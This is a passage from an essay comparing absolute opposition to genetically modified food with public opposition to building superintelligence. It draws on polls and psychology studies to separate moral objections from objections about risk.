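Arguments about safety may still be a poor way to change people's minds. In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported trying four types of argument on absolute opponents of genetically engineered (GE) food. The arguments addressed playing God, naturalness, safety and the moral case for GE food. Between 9 and 31 percent of people changed their minds, depending on the argument. According to the talk's full title, opposition "responds specifically to moral countering", so the moral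 argument presumably persuaded 31 percent. If so, the safety argument persuaded at most 18 percent.

Someone who ignores evidence that GM food is safe may object only to the danger, and distrust whoever is offering the evidence. That is consistent with the finding that most opponents would welcome GM food in a world where it was safe. A Pew survey that Scott et al. cite found that in 2015, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public.

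### What people mean by "playing God"

Comstock classed the objection that genetic engineering is unnatural as intrinsic, and many people would class "playing God" the same way. *Playing God and tampering with nature* (Carter, Mankad and colleagues, 2021) examined how the phrase was used in a survey of 4,593 Australians about synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things. Some respondents who raised this objection also described specific worries about risk.

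The charge of "playing God" can be a prediction. An article in Scientific American explains the charge against biotechnologists as a belief that such hubris is "bound to bring enormous disaster upon ourselves". For people who mean that, a long period without disaster should count as evidence against the charge.

Others may be expressing a feeling they have not yet put into words. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found that people who are easily "creeped out" by strange and slightly abnormal events were more likely to want absolute restrictions on GM food. Once the researchers separated this feeling from disgust, a tendency to feel disgust did not predict wanting such restrictions. Unease about strange things often fades as they become familiar, though Midgley would say it can also be the start of a good argument.

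The Australian survey does not show that people who object to "playing God" are objecting only to risk. Esther, the campaigner whose leaflets mention only danger, also has a religious objection, which she might keep even if engineers resolved her safety concerns. To learn which objection matters more to people like her, a researcher would have to ask whether they would still object if the risk were gone.

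What someone says about a technology is weak evidence of whether they object to it in itself or because of its risks. A person who says "never" may be afraid, and might change their mind if they believed the danger had passed. Others talk only about risk but may already believe the technology is wrong, and will keep finding risks.

### Who is in the 64 percent

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence often cite Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute in late September and early October 2025. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and asked how it should be developed.

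In the press release for the Statement on Superintelligence, Hardin reports that 64 percent of the sample wanted nobody to develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement" that people can keep it safe and under control. That figure combines the 30 percent who said it should never be developed with the about 34 percent who chose to wait until it could be made safe. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) does mention the "never" answer in its summary of the result.

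So almost half of the people whom the press release presents as wanting a condition met chose an answer that set no condition. If they all meant it, evidence of safety could bring public support to at most 70 percent, which may or may not count as the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement requires.

The respondents were less strict about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human professionals but not surpass them. Seventeen percent said nobody should ever develop it, and 40 percent wanted to wait until it was safe. The rise from 17 percent to 30 percent for superintelligence could mean that some people object to humanity being surpassed, or just that people find a more powerful machine more frightening.

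The poll cannot show which explanation is right, because respondents had no way to say that making superhuman AI was a sin. They rated six reasons not to develop it, nearly all of which described something bad that might happen. Two-thirds thought possible human extinction was a good reason, and as many said the same of AI becoming impossible to control. The vaguest reason, "transformation of human society and values", was supported by 61 percent.

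Some of the 30 percent would probably change their minds if a researcher asked them to imagine a harmless machine, as opponents of GM food did. Others might have chosen "never" because they did not expect anyone to solve the safety problem and had no other way to say so.

### What polls show about believers

Bryson Gillette's report breaks its results down by age, party, income and knowledge of AI, but not by religion. Surveys that do cover religion have used different questions. In September 2025 Lifeway Research questioned 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers, and 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI’s impact on Christianity*. Among evangelicals the figure was 67 percent. Concern about AI's effect on the faith is weak evidence of whether churchgoers think anyone should build a superintelligence.

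*Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (Church Times, 2025) reports on a Pew Research survey of about 5,000 Americans. In the survey, 73 percent wanted AI to play "no role at all" in advising people about their faith in God, while respondents largely welcomed its use in weather forecasting. Like the pope and the Rome roundtable, they seem most willing to say "never" about particular uses of AI.

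In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) showed Americans some of Pope Leo's statements about AI without naming him. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with the statements at similar rates, so at least some of his ideas appeal to people who don't share his faith. Only 22 percent agreed with Yudkowsky that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone will die.

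None of these polls shows how many Catholics, Muslims or evangelicals would say "never" to superintelligence and how many "not until it is safe". To find out, pollsters would have to offer both answers and then ask those who chose "never" whether they would accept a machine they knew to be harmless.

Religious people may not be the most likely to oppose a technology absolutely. In Scott et al., religiosity did not help predict support for restrictions on GM food. The researchers suspect that conservatives value nature as God's creation, while liberals value it because they feel connected to it.

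### How far the findings carry over to superintelligence

The comparison between GM food and superintelligence has limits. By 2016 people had been eating GM food for about 20 years, so anyone who feared it could look at what had happened. There will be no such record when people decide whether to build the first superintelligence. The opponents who welcomed GM food in an imaginary safe world were also imagining something familiar, whereas most people have little idea what living with a harmless superintelligence would be like.

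Most scientists thought GM food was safe and worried about it less than the public did, whereas some leading AI researchers have warned about AI. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 72 percent of those who knew most about what AI can already do wanted superhuman AI never developed or delayed until it was safe, compared with 49 percent of those who knew least. Safety evidence might be more persuasive if it came from the researchers who had given such warnings. But about one person in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and a scientific consensus would probably not persuade them.

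The size of the possible loss matters too. Baron and Leshner's participants relented when the risk of harm was one in ten million, but the worst harms they considered were rare deaths and the loss of several wild species. Someone who accepts those odds for wheat might still refuse them if the possible harm were human extinction.

The people in these studies mostly gave quick answers about something they had not thought much about. That is a good reason to doubt a poll respondent who says "never", but a weaker reason to doubt a theologian who has considered the counterexamples, or a believer like Thomas, who would say he has already imagined a harmless machine.
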